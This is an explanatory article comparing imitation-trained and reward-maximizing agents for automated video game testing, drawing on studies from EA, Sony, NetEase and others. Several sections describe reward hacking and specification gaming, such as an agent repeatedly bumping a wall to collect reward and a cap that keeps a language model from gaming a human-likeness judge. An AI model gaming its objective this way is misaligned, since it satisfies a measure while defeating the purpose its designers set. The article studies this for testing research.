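# Human-like and reward-maximizing agents in automated playtesting

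## Two ways to build an agent that tests a game

Automated playtesting uses software, called a playtesting agent, to play a video game so that its developers can learn about it. Studios and researchers build two main kinds of agent. A human-like agent makes choices that resemble those of real players or human testers. A reward-maximizing agent tries to get the highest score on a specified measure, whether or not it plays like a person, and it sometimes does this in ways that ordinary players would never try. Which kind a studio should use depends on what it wants to find out.

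### What testers look for

Before there were agents, playtesting relied on people. They play an unfinished game, designers study what happened, and the cycle repeats until release and often after it. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) describe agents they built at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). They say playtesting serves to remove bugs that break the game and to check that playing it delivers the experience the designers intended. Most software testing has no close counterpart to the second purpose. A spreadsheet passes if it computes correctly, but a game can work correctly and still be boring or too hard for its players.

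Politowski, Petrillo and Guéhéneuc (2021), in *A Survey of Video Game Testing*, reviewed research papers, developers' talks and project postmortems, and found that studios tested games almost exclusively by having people play them. Automated tests become outdated when the design changes every week, and randomness in a game makes it hard to specify the correct outcome in advance. But manual testing is slow. EA's shooter *Battlefield V* required tests of 601 features, which would take about half a million hours by hand, or some 300 work-years, according to *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023).

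In the broad sense, a bug is any behavior of the game that its developers did not intend. A crash stops the program, so it is obvious when an agent has triggered one. A player can also get stuck, in a pit with no way out or between two objects, while the program keeps running normally. An exploit doesn't interrupt play at all. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a bug that gives a player an unfair advantage, for instance by letting them walk through a wall or hide inside a solid object where opponents cannot see them.

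A level can also work as designed but be too hard. There is no broken state to detect, and the only evidence is how players fare, so an agent that plays far better or far worse than people will produce misleading results.

Bugs of each kind also vary in severity. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026), of the studio Riot Games, separate blocking bugs, which end a playthrough, from recoverable ones. For example, one of their agents got stuck between a cart and a large rock, thrashed about until it came free, and continued its quest. To test their system, they planted 48 defects in a role-playing game. Of these, 37 broke the game's intended mechanics, progression or state, and 11 were what they call design concerns, such as a quest item that drops 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. A player can still finish that quest, but doing so is very tedious.

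### Copying people and collecting reward

Both kinds of agent need a rule for choosing what to do. At each moment the game is in some state $s$ (where the character stands, what is nearby, how much health remains), and the agent takes an action $a$. The rule is the agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In many current agents the policy is a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and training changes $\theta$ until the policy does well on some objective. The two approaches use different objectives.

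Imitation learning starts from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a person's play, stored as the sequence of states the person met and the actions the person took. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, and Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*, write its objective in essentially this form, where $D$ is the set of demonstrations:

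$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The formula takes the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the person's action at each recorded moment, then averages these logarithms. Training makes this average as large as possible. The logarithm heavily penalizes giving a recorded action a very low probability: an action given probability 0.5 contributes about −0.7 to the average, and one given 0.001 contributes about −6.9. The average is therefore highest when the policy matches the frequencies in the data. If 7 of 10 recorded players turned left at a fork, the policy does best by turning left with probability 0.7, and would do worse by always turning left. The formula doesn't include the game's score, so clever moves and blunders count equally.

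Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the recordings with a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action. Someone has to choose these numbers. In one navigation task, which Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, took over from earlier work, the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and small amounts for coming closer to it, loses 1 for dying, and loses 0.01 at every step so that it will hurry. The agent begins by acting more or less at random, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The objective is the expected discounted reward:

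$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the expectation averages over chance events in the game and the policy's own randomness. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now. The formula includes no data from human players. Cloning matches how often people choose each action, but if turning left leads to even slightly more expected reward than turning right, the optimal policy under this objective turns left every time.

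Two other methods also come up often. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also seeks a high score, but it searches for good moves during play by simulating the game ahead. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2019) divides it into four repeated steps: select a promising position among those already explored, add one untried continuation, play on from there using a simple default rule, and use the resulting score to update the value of every position along the way. When the time allowed runs out, the agent makes the move with the best results. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's demonstrations, infers a reward that would explain them, and then trains an agent to collect that reward. The agent is meant to pursue the person's aims even in levels the person never played.

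The newest testing agents fit neither approach well. Maniar and Banatt give a general-purpose language model tools for moving, talking and fighting in the game, and an instruction such as "win the game". They did not train it on recordings of players or on a game reward. A prompt can make it play as a fighter or a diplomat, but they do not claim that it faithfully emulates human behavior.

### A level with a hole in it

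An invented level illustrates the difference between the two objectives. A player earns 1 point for walking down a corridor from the start to the exit. The designers forgot to give one wall collision detection, the check that stops characters from passing through solid objects, so a player can also walk through that wall and take a shortcut worth 2 points. The session ends at the exit, so a player can earn only one of these rewards. Real players went through the wall in one of every 1,000 recorded sessions.

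A cloned agent trained long enough on a large, representative set of those sessions would go through the wall about once in 1,000 runs and take the corridor in the rest. A small set could easily contain no session in which anyone goes through the wall. Nothing in the objective would then push the policy toward the wall, and the agent might never go through it.

A reward-maximizing agent would start by wandering. Eventually it would go through the faulty wall by accident and collect 2 points. Training would make that path more likely, and the finished policy would use the hole almost every time, however rarely players do. But if the agent explored poorly and settled on the corridor, which earns 1 point, before it ever touched the wall, it might stay on that route.

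Bergdahl and colleagues ran half of this comparison at EA, in a small test level where one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible geometry that makes an object solid. A scripted agent that followed a navigation mesh, a premade map of walkable routes, never went through the wall because the map did not include that route. Their RL agent covered the level evenly early in training, and by the end it walked straight through the wall to reach its goals. They did not test a cloned agent in the same level, so we have to work out what one would do there from the mathematics of its objective.

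### Exploits, loopholes and specification gaming

The hole in the wall is an exploit if it gives players who use it an unfair advantage over those who walk. It is also a loophole, a broader term for any way to earn reward that the designer of the reward or of the game did not intend. The two designers may be different people, and they make different mistakes.

Ariyurek and colleagues ran into the other sort of loophole, where the fault is in the reward rather than the game. They wanted their agents to check that walls in small grid-based games were solid, and the natural way to do this is to reward an agent for walking into them. But if each bump earns a reward, the agent can bump the same wall forever. The researchers dealt with this by recording which interactions the agent had already tested.

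Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for behavior like this, which satisfies the literal objective but misses its purpose. Sestini and colleagues count it among the drawbacks of RL for game designers, since the trained agent will exploit its reward function regardless of what the designer intended. Such behavior helps a studio when the agent exploits the game itself, such as by beating a level through a route its designers overlooked, but it wastes testing time when the agent exploits the testing reward, such as by bumping the same wall repeatedly to collect a bonus.

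### An agent can be both

An agent can be both human-like and reward-maximizing, because the first term describes its behavior and the second describes the objective behind that behavior. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, define human-likeness as a range of skill and style that people can reach, and their definition does not specify how an agent should achieve them.

Milani and colleagues compared three agents, all trained by RL, on the simple task of running from a starting point to a goal in a commercial combat game. They rewarded two of the agents only for arriving quickly and safely. They also penalized the third, their own, for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and gave it finer control over turning. All three did the task about equally well, taking around 60 steps per run. Human judges then watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and said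 which moved more like a human would in the real world. The median judge picked the person 83% of the time against each of the first two agents, but only 50% of the time against the third, which is the rate expected from guessing.

That result is about how movement looks in short clips. It does not show that the agent would choose the same routes as players or get lost in the same places, which are often the similarities that matter for playtesting.

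There are other ways to combine the two. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut human demonstrations into short segments, distill these into a limited set of movements, and let RL choose only from that set. They tested the method on a simulated robot hand that opens doors and hammers nails, so its use in games is still conjecture. Inverse reinforcement learning also combines the two, since the human-like testers of Ariyurek and colleagues are RL or MCTS agents that pursue goals inferred from human testers.

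One can even make human-likeness the reward. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) does this for written text. A language model compares the trained model's response with a real person's and rates, from 1 to 7, which seems more likely to be the human one. The reward stops rising at 5. Without this cap, training could push the model toward responses that the judge rates as more human than real people's, which would be specification gaming again.

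### Deciding what counts as a fault

Neither agent's objective refers to bugs. In the invented level, the reward-maximizing agent produces a score of 2 and a recording of a character passing through a wall, but someone still has to recognize that the character should not be able to do this. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that reaching a faulty behavior and recognizing it as faulty are different abilities, and that a skilled player can miss a defect in plain view. The person or program that recognizes faults is called a test oracle.

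The oracle can be crude for some faults. Bergdahl and colleagues located all five traps in one of their test levels by plotting where agents had run out of time. Ariyurek and colleagues wrote a program that compares each run with the designer's rules for how the game may progress, though it does not check for visual glitches. Exploits are harder to detect because an exploit and a good strategy can produce similar scores. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at EA (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026) trained RL agents to find many different ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Six matched exploits that human testers had already found. The method cannot distinguish exploits from scoring chances the designers intended, so a person who knows the game reviews what the agents find.

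Language models can take over part of the judging. Maniar and Banatt's agent writes a ticket stating what it expected, what it observed and whether it could continue. A separate model then checks the ticket against the recorded play and the game's source code. With this procedure, the best agents found 31 of the 48 planted defects. But the judging model was also given the list of planted defects, which a studio testing an unfinished game would not have.

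## The case for agents that play like people

Whether a confirmed fault is worth fixing depends largely on whether any customer will run into it. A studio tests a game to learn what will happen when customers play it, so its agents should play like them, going where customers go and having trouble where they have trouble. Suppose an agent can fall through a floor only by pressing forty buttons in one second with perfect timing. No customer will ever do this, but someone on the staff still has to watch the recording, try to repeat the fall by hand and decide whether to repair the floor.

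The point about staff time is only an argument, because Zhao and colleagues and Sestini and colleagues, whose work at EA supplies much of the evidence for human-like agents, did not count the hours that testers lose to such findings. The case for human-like agents is stronger when a designer wants to know how the game will feel to play. A designer can't find out whether a map is confusing by watching an agent that never gets lost. Fuchs and colleagues, whose own agents search for exploits, describe human-like agents as a way to show designers what to expect from users and to balance a game's strategies against each other. Such agents are used for the same reason to predict how hard a new *Candy Crush* level will be. Luo and colleagues warn that a deliberately unusual test can be valuable for checking robustness and still predict usability poorly.

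### Skill and style

Zhao and colleagues judge human-likeness by skill and style. Skill is how efficiently an agent completes the task it was built for. Style is how a player engages with the game and what makes the play enjoyable, a definition they admit is vague.

Strong agents often play in ways that people can't, because they can rely on computing power, memory or reaction times that no person has. If an agent wins every duel in a shooter by firing a hundredth of a second after an enemy appears, designers can learn almost nothing from its win rate about whether the duel is fair to human players. Making the agent weaker may not help. If it keeps its reflexes but misses on purpose, it may win as often as an average player without playing like a person.

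One remedy is to give the agent only the information that a player has. *GUI agents*, which look at the screen and use the keyboard and mouse, go furthest in this direction. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) therefore presents them as the natural substitute for human playtesters. But they can still play worse than people. Luo and colleagues report that on a set of 20 games, such agents had a success rate of 68 to 76% when allowed ten attempts, compared with 92% for people. The agents failed mostly on split-second timing and small interface elements.

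Style is much harder to measure than skill. Zhao and colleagues sketch a measure that compares two sets of recordings, $V$ and $W$, by the sequences of actions in them. In simplified form it is a weighted sum:

$$D(V,W) = \sum_{n} c_n \, d(v_n, w_n)$$

Here $v_n$ and $w_n$ are the frequencies of action sequences of length $n$ in the two sets, and $d$ is a standard distance between probability distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The weights $c_n$ determine how much the longer sequences count. For example, if two players crouch and fire equally often, but one crouches before firing and the other afterwards, only sequences longer than one action distinguish them.

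A small distance between two sets of recordings means that they are alike, not that the game is fun. Zhao and colleagues rely on designers' feedback to judge whether it is fun before launch. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that defining and measuring human-likeness is harder than choosing an imitation method, and proposes approaching the problem by eliminating behavior that is clearly not human.

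### An agent that knew only what players know

Zhao and colleagues limited an agent's information in this way in a mobile game still in development. Players gather resources and spend them on upgrades, and the designers wanted to know how a competent player would progress early on. The researchers chose a goal that an expert reaches in about five minutes and trained RL agents that acted once a second. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each invalid action, such as ordering an upgrade without enough resources, and 0.1 for choosing to do nothing.

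Some agents received the complete state of the game, including a list of the available actions. Others received only what the screen showed, plus what a player could have inferred and remembered, such as the price of an upgrade after looking at the building. These restricted agents learned more slowly and finished with lower scores. In some runs they kept attempting invalid actions, because a refused action leaves the game almost unchanged and a policy with almost no randomness will then repeat the same action.

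A person would probably have given up after a few tries, so the repetition was not very human. But it made the team wonder whether people also had trouble telling which actions were valid. They asked people for more feedback, and the designers concluded that the game needed better visual cues.

Here the agent's play raised the question, and people answered it. The agent was trained to maximize reward, without any recordings of human play. It was a useful stand-in for players because its information was limited. An agent that can read a list of valid actions cannot reveal that players have no such list. Training was slow, however, and even an agent given the complete state took several hours to learn to play five minutes of the game competently.

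### Teaching a style by playing it

EA's designers wanted agents that would test an open-world shooter in several recognizable styles. An aggressive agent attacks its enemies, and a sniper finds a good spot and waits for them. An explorer visits as many places as it can, while a sneaky agent pursues its objective, and both try to avoid combat. In *Automated Play-Testing through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble likewise argue that designers need automated tests that anticipate the different ways to play.

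Zhao and colleagues saw no straightforward way to write a reward for an expert's style, and RL often needs thousands of episodes. So the designers played in the style they wanted, and the researchers built Markov models from the recordings. Each model is essentially a lookup table. For each combination of situation and last few actions, it lists what the designer did next and how often, and the agent chooses among those actions with the same frequencies.

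Exact situations almost never recur in a game where positions and speeds vary continuously. The researchers therefore rounded the numbers and built several tables that differed in how coarsely they rounded and how much history they included. If the finest table has no entry for an enemy 20 meters away, the agent may be able to use an entry in a coarser table that covers any distance between 15 and 30 meters. When the agent misbehaves, the designer can take over the controls mid-game and record a better example, which takes precedence over the older ones. *Towards Interactive Training of Non-Player Characters in Video Games* (2019) describes the same process, in which the designer adds demonstrations until satisfied with the character.

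The method had trouble with situations that people rarely get into. Competent players seldom get stuck against a wall, so the recordings contained few examples of getting free, and a blocked agent could behave erratically. The researchers added simple rules for avoiding obstacles, let the agent play to produce 5 to 20 times more data, and trained a small neural network on the result. The process needed about five minutes of demonstrations, one local processor and a few hours of interactive training. They contrast this with OpenAI's bot for one-on-one *Dota 2* matches, which used 60,000 processor cores and about 300 years of play per day. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because only OpenAI's bot had to play as well as possible.

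The people in these recordings were designers, so a sneaky agent trained this way reproduces a designer's idea of a sneaky customer. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the agent with customers. Luo and colleagues state the general requirement that the human reference must match the decision the evaluation is meant to inform.

### Designers try imitation learning

Sestini and colleagues gave designers an even more direct part in the training. A designer marks a goal in the level, lists the objects the agent should notice, and records a few playthroughs to the goal (four on average in their work). The agent trains on these recordings and then plays while the designer watches. If it goes wrong, the designer takes over and demonstrates what to do from there, and the agent trains again with the new demonstration added. This procedure, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), addresses a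 weakness of plain behavioral cloning, in which one small mistake takes the agent into a situation missing from the recordings, where it is likely to make another.

They compared this agent with two RL agents on three tasks. One had a simple reward for getting closer to the goal. The other had a hand-made reward that led it through a series of intermediate goals.

| Task | Agent | Success | Training time | Success in a changed level | Distance from demonstrated path |
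|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door with a button and reach the goal | Imitation | 95% | 1 minute | 96% | 6.8 |
| | RL, simple reward | 91% | 5.0 hours | 90% | 8.4 |
| | RL, tuned reward | 95% | 4.5 hours | 90% | 8.1 |
| Follow a complicated route with an elevator, a bridge and a wall to destroy | Imitation | 90% | 4 minutes | not measured | 7.7 |
| | RL, simple reward | 0% | 18.2 hours | not measured | 28.1 |
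| | RL, tuned reward | 92% | 13.6 hours | not measured | 9.5 |
| Cross an unfinished city that keeps changing | Imitation | 81% | 13 minutes | 78% | 46.1 |
| | RL, simple reward | 0% | 16.5 hours | 0% | 80.2 |
| | RL, tuned reward | 86% | 4.1 hours | 87% | 16.8 |

The large difference in training time matters to a designer who wants to move a wall and see the effect within hours. Imitation's advantage is less clear in the other columns. In the city, the tuned RL agent succeeded more often and stayed much closer to the demonstrated path. Sestini and colleagues answer that a designer could not realistically build the reward that agent used, because doing so takes expertise and many attempts. On the complicated route, RL also found a different way to the goal. The researchers did not want this for the task, but they say it would be very useful for detecting exploits.

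They then surveyed 16 professional designers (level, game and gameplay), found through snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. The designers had a median of 7.5 years of experience, and most knew little about machine learning. After watching a video of the method, 81.2% agreed that automated validation inside the game editor is useful, and 93% thought the agents could help them validate their own content. Of the designers, 41.1% thought the method adds value compared with scripted agents, and 23.5% thought it could replace scripting entirely.

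These figures call for some caution. Several of the published percentages cannot come from 16 people. For example, the share who do not use automatic validation is given as 83.3%, which would fit 15 out of 18. Participants who know the people recruiting them may also share the recruiters' enthusiasm, and watching a video is a much weaker test of a tool than working with it for a month.

The designers' doubts are at least as informative. Some wondered whether the method would work in games with more complicated mechanics. One objected that people play very differently from bots, which makes it hard to rely on AI alone. Another thought that busy level designers would not make time to record demonstrations, and should not have to teach an agent how to recover from a mistake. A further complaint was that the video showed nothing a level designer would find new or unexpected.

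The designers rated what a testing agent needs on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the highest rating, 6.81, to exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs. Adapting to variations of a situation and explaining failures both got 6.50. Exact imitation of the demonstrations got 4.56, the second-lowest of nine ratings. This low rating doesn't necessarily count against human-like agents, because the survey defined imitation as replicating the demonstrations exactly, which is narrower than playing as customers would. Sestini and colleagues interpret the answers as a request for agents that better represent how unpredictable players are. But the top rating for exploration shows that these designers wanted more than a copy of their own play.

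### Sony's EVOLUTE

Plain cloning can fail even when the recordings are good. Say a car is heading for a rock, and half the recorded drivers steer fully left, written $-1$, while the other half steer fully right, written $+1$. Cloning methods often train the network to output a single steering value $f$ with the smallest average squared error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2 = f^2 + 1$$

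The error is smallest at $f = 0$, so the agent drives straight into the rock, which none of the drivers did.

Amadori, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Imitation Learning for Automated Game Testing*, built a system called EVOLUTE at Sony Interactive Entertainment to avoid this. It uses ordinary behavioral cloning for the buttons, where the choice is only to press or not to press. For steering and throttle it uses an energy-based model, a network that takes a situation $s$ and a possible action $a$ and outputs a number $E_\theta(s,a)$, called the energy. Low energy means that the action is likely in that situation. During training, the network sees each recorded action beside a set of fake actions $\tilde a_j$ and learns to tell them apart by minimizing this loss:

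$$-\log \frac{e^{-E_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{-E_\theta(s,a)} + \sum_j e^{-E_\theta(s,\tilde a_j)}}$$

The loss falls when the recorded action has lower energy than the fakes. In the rock example, left and right can both end up with low energy while straight ahead has high energy. During play, the system compares many candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest energy, so it picks one side.

The researchers tested EVOLUTE in *Hardware Rivals*, a game of combat between armed vehicles. They trained it on 60 recorded matches, about two hours of play in all. Amadori and colleagues say in a summary for Sony's website that several hundred hours are usually required. Over 20 test matches, EVOLUTE averaged about 2 kills and consistently kept driving until the match ended. The plain cloning agent always hit an obstacle before it could get a kill.

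Amadori and colleagues also compared where the agents went on the map with where the recorded players had gone. One measure was the overlap between the two distributions, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. EVOLUTE scored 0.45 and plain cloning 0.16, a large improvement that still leaves more than half of the distribution unmatched. They did not count bugs, so their results show that EVOLUTE can drive, fight and get around the map, as a tester must, but not that it finds faults.

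### Stale and scarce demonstrations

Design changes make recordings of play outdated too. A recording made on Monday may show a path that no longer exists on Friday. Recordings are also scarcest before release, when a studio most needs testing, because the game has no customers yet. This is the main objection to building test agents from human play.

The studio Eidos-Montréal points out that replaying recorded button presses works only if the game is completely deterministic, because even a little randomness can cause errors that compound until the test fails. A trained policy is more flexible because it responds to the current state of the game. Ariyurek and colleagues count this as an advantage of their human-like testers, which can test levels that their human testers didn't play. Sestini and colleagues' imitation agent did as well in the altered version of the door level as in the original.

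Larger changes require new training, but supporters of imitation reply that a designer can record a few more runs and have a new agent within minutes. Zhao and colleagues also reduce the need for retraining by using stable features of the game instead of the picture on the screen, because the art can change overnight. Celemin (2025), of the publisher Tencent, writes in *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* that developers must repeat the whole resource-intensive RL process whenever a level changes in an important way, and that imitation takes fewer resources as long as demonstrations are available. His system has one module that decides where to explore and another, trained by imitation or RL, that moves the character there. If the game's mechanics change, only the movement module needs retraining.

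In *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2024) train agents on altered copies of recorded data, aiming to reduce the large number of samples they need to cope with unfamiliar situations. In *Enhancing Automated Video Game Regression Testing through Behavior-Driven Development and Imitation Learning*, Mastain and Petrillo (2026) combine imitation and RL with plain-language descriptions of how the game should behave, to check that features still work after a change.

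The reply is convincing for small changes. For bigger ones, Sestini and colleagues concede that generalization is "far from solved" and that agents trained on one set of demonstrations often cannot adapt to a different situation.

The shortage of customers before release is harder to overcome. Designers can supply the few recordings that these methods need, but they know where the door is and which button opens it, so an agent trained on their play may walk straight past the spot where a newcomer would get lost. Recordings of outside playtesters would help, but the studio would then have to organize the human sessions it hoped to avoid.

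## The case for agents that maximize a reward

A reward-maximizing agent needs no recordings of play, so a studio can use it before the game has any customers. It also lacks the knowledge that makes designers poor stand-ins for newcomers. Bergdahl and colleagues point out that an RL agent, unlike a human tester, has no prior understanding of how the designers meant people to play. They concede that this could look like a disadvantage, but argue that it helps the agent find exploits. For example, human players expect walls to be solid, but an agent that has never learned this will walk into a wall as readily as down a corridor.

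A program that presses buttons at random has no built-in assumptions about walls either, so lacking them is not enough reason to train an agent. But an agent that learns to score can reach parts of a game that random play rarely reaches. Training also makes the agent repeat whatever earns reward, so an action that first earned it by accident becomes behavior that a tester can watch and try to reproduce.

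### EA's test levels

Bergdahl and colleagues tested their argument in four small levels of the kind found in first-person shooters. One was the level with the wall that lacked a collision mesh. Another was similar but also contained the five traps. In the other two, the agent had to jump and climb to reach its goals, and one also had moving platforms.

The agents always started from the same place, so they could reach other areas only by exploring. Their inputs were their speed, rotation, position relative to the goal and readings from 12 rays that detect nearby objects. They earned a small reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, so stepping back and forth gained them nothing. The researchers used the same learning algorithm, settings and reward throughout. The reward included nothing specific to traps or missing walls, but the agents found both.

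A navigation mesh is of little use for finding traps, because players tend to get stuck in places nobody expected them to go. Lu, Stevenson and Verwey write in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* that big-budget games often ship with bugs that drop the player through the floor or trap them in a wall.

RL agents reveal different things about a level at different stages of training. In the level with the faulty wall, the agents still covered the whole area evenly after 5 million steps, which is useful for checking that every part works, but they stopped doing so once they learned the shortcut. In the level with moving platforms, one goal could be reached only by jumping onto two thin ledges, and the agents managed this only at the end of training. A studio would therefore need agents from both early and late in training to get broad coverage and also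 test what takes skill to reach.

The agents needed 88 million frames of practice to reach 80% of the maximum reward in the level with the faulty wall, 299 million in the climbing level, and 342 million once the platforms moved. If each frame counts as one action, a person making ten actions a second would need more than three months of nonstop play to match the smallest figure. EA's setup, with a training server and four other machines, made about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers equate to 3,000 human players. The method therefore depends on running a game much faster than people play it, which is easier with a small test level than with a finished game.

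Bergdahl and colleagues suggest that training time could also indicate how hard a level would be for people. The three training times they report rise with the complexity of the task, but the researchers did not compare them with how often players fail. A machine may also need a long time to learn something that a person understands immediately.

The researchers also claim that RL agents behave more like human players than scripted agents do, because they learn by playing, and that this makes them more likely to find bugs. This seems to contradict the argument from ignorance, but the two claims are compatible if RL agents resemble players in their freedom of movement. A scripted agent follows the shortest approved route, while an RL agent has the controls of a gamepad and, like a player, can go wherever the game physically lets it. The researchers did not measure this resemblance, however,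 and an agent that takes the same path through a wall every time does not move around a level as a crowd of players would.

The researchers built these levels and added the faults themselves. They recommend RL as a complement to scripts and say that training is much easier on single, isolated tasks.

### Wuji

Some bugs appear only after a player has got far into the game. An agent that only explores may never complete the difficult tasks that come before such a bug, while an agent trained only to win may rush past it. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system designed to address this problem by pursuing both progress and exploration.

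Zheng and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese game company NetEase, analyzed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four test oracles. According to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), the oracles cover crashes, points where the agent gets stuck, games that are too easy or too hard, and logical errors, in which the game enters an invalid state.

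*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) describes how the system trains its agents, starting with a population of neural-network policies with random settings. An evolutionary algorithm then selects among them so that the population explores different parts of the game, and RL improves their ability to complete the mission.

Selection of this kind, called multi-objective optimization, scores each aim separately. Suppose policy A completes 80% of a mission and visits 100 different game states, B completes 50% and visits 300, and C completes 40% and visits 90. C is worse than A on both counts, so the algorithm can drop it. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so the algorithm keeps both as starting points for new policies. If it combined the two aims into one score, either A or B would score higher, and the other kind of play might disappear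 from the population.

Zheng and colleagues ran Wuji on a simple maze game and two popular commercial games. In the commercial games, it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. Three is a small number, but finding unknown bugs addresses a complaint that game professionals make about this research. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), one of them objected to a different testing agent, which its makers had tested on pre-defined bugs: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about".

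Wuji did less well in later tests. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *GBGallery*, took 76 bugs from the development records of five NetEase games and put them back into playable versions. They ran five testing methods for 12 hours on each game and repeated every run five times.

| Method | How it works | Average share of game states covered | Average share of bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks actions at random | 42.9% | 15.0% |
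| DQN | RL that estimates how much reward each action will bring | 44.6% | 18.7% |
| A2C | RL that trains a policy together with a critic that rates its actions | 41.7% | 16.6% |
| A2C with curiosity | The same, with extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states | 51.6% | 22.6% |
| Wuji | Evolution combined with RL | 49.6% | 23.2% |

Wuji found the most bugs, but only about 18 of the 76, compared with 11 for random play. Plain A2C was barely better than random play, but adding a reward for unfamiliar states brought it almost to Wuji's level. So most of the benefit in these games came from rewarding both score and exploration. Thirty-six of the bugs were never found by any method. Even for these modest results, the methods did not have to recognize faults, because Li and colleagues had built a detector for each bug.

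Training helped agents find some bugs and kept them from finding others. In a tower defense game, where players build towers to hold off monsters, certain skills become available only in the last 45 seconds of a match. One of these skills did nothing and another crashed the game. Random play never lasted long enough to use them, but some of the trained agents did. In the same game, a player who destroyed all of their own towers would see an attack strength of 10 on the screen when it should have been 0. Only random play found this bug. The reward went up when an agent added a tower and down when it destroyed one, so the trained agents had learned never to destroy all of their towers, which was the only way to expose the bug.

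Similarly, in *Justice Online*, a large online role-playing game, random play found four bugs that every other method missed. All four were in states where the agent could already have completed its task. The trained agents never reached those states because they completed the task first to collect the large reward for doing so.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, found the same rigidity when they rebuilt Wuji as a rival for TITAN, their own testing agent based on a language model. They used 20 tasks from two commercial online role-playing games. Wuji completed about 82% of the tasks. In the first game it found 5 bugs, compared with 9 for TITAN and 2 for professional testers who were new to the game. (The paper's counts for the second game differ from one table to another.)

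One bug that Wuji missed froze the game when players used an item with an on-screen button instead of from the inventory. Wuji had settled on using the inventory, which worked, so it never triggered the bug. This comparison probably understates what Wuji can do, because Wang and colleagues gave it at most 60 minutes per task, while Li and colleagues gave it 12 hours. But more time may not help, because Li and colleagues observed that RL agents play with a fixed strategy after a while and that their results hardly changed beyond 12 hours.

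### One forward against the goalkeeper

A fixed strategy is an even bigger obstacle when a studio is looking for exploits, because the agent will keep using the best one and never show the others. In July 2026, Fuchs and colleagues reported on an attempt to solve this problem at EA with a development version of *NHL 26*. EA's human testers look for moves that beat the game's goalkeeper too reliably, and they have to repeat the search every time the developers change the goalkeeper.

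The researchers put a single RL-controlled forward against the goalkeeper. The forward started near the center line and earned a reward for each goal. To speed up learning, it also earned smaller rewards when the puck got closer to the goal and when it took a shot that the game's internal formula rated as promising.

To keep the agent's moves within reach of a person, the researchers gave it the controls that a player has: two sticks, four buttons and a trigger. It could choose a new action only once every 5 frames, and the program smoothed its stick movements with an exponential moving average. In the usual form of this average, with the researchers' smoothing factor of 0.2, the position $x_t$ that the game receives depends on the position $u_t$ that the agent asks for:

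$$x_t = 0.2\,u_t + 0.8\,x_{t-1}$$

If the stick is fully left ($-1$) and the agent chooses fully right ($+1$), the game receives $-0.6$, $-0.28$ and $-0.02$ over the first three steps, and the stick passes the center only at the fourth. This smoothing prevents the agent from moving the stick back and forth faster than a thumb could.

The limits do not make the agent's abilities fully human. If the game runs at 60 frames a second, the agent can respond to a change within a twelfth of a second, whereas people usually need a fifth of a second or more. It also receives the exact position and speed of the puck and the goalkeeper, which a human player has to judge by eye. Human testers had already found several of the agent's moves by hand, which is better evidence that people can carry out at least some of them.

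### Twenty runs and two ways to score

Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 agents in the ordinary way, each with a different random starting point. They used an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic, which they chose for its strong exploration. It adds a bonus for unpredictability to the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

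$H$ is the entropy of the policy. If the agent is choosing among buttons, $H$ is zero when it always presses the same one and highest when it presses each equally often. The number $\alpha$ sets how much this variety counts relative to reward. The entropy bonus keeps the agent from settling too early on the first thing that works.

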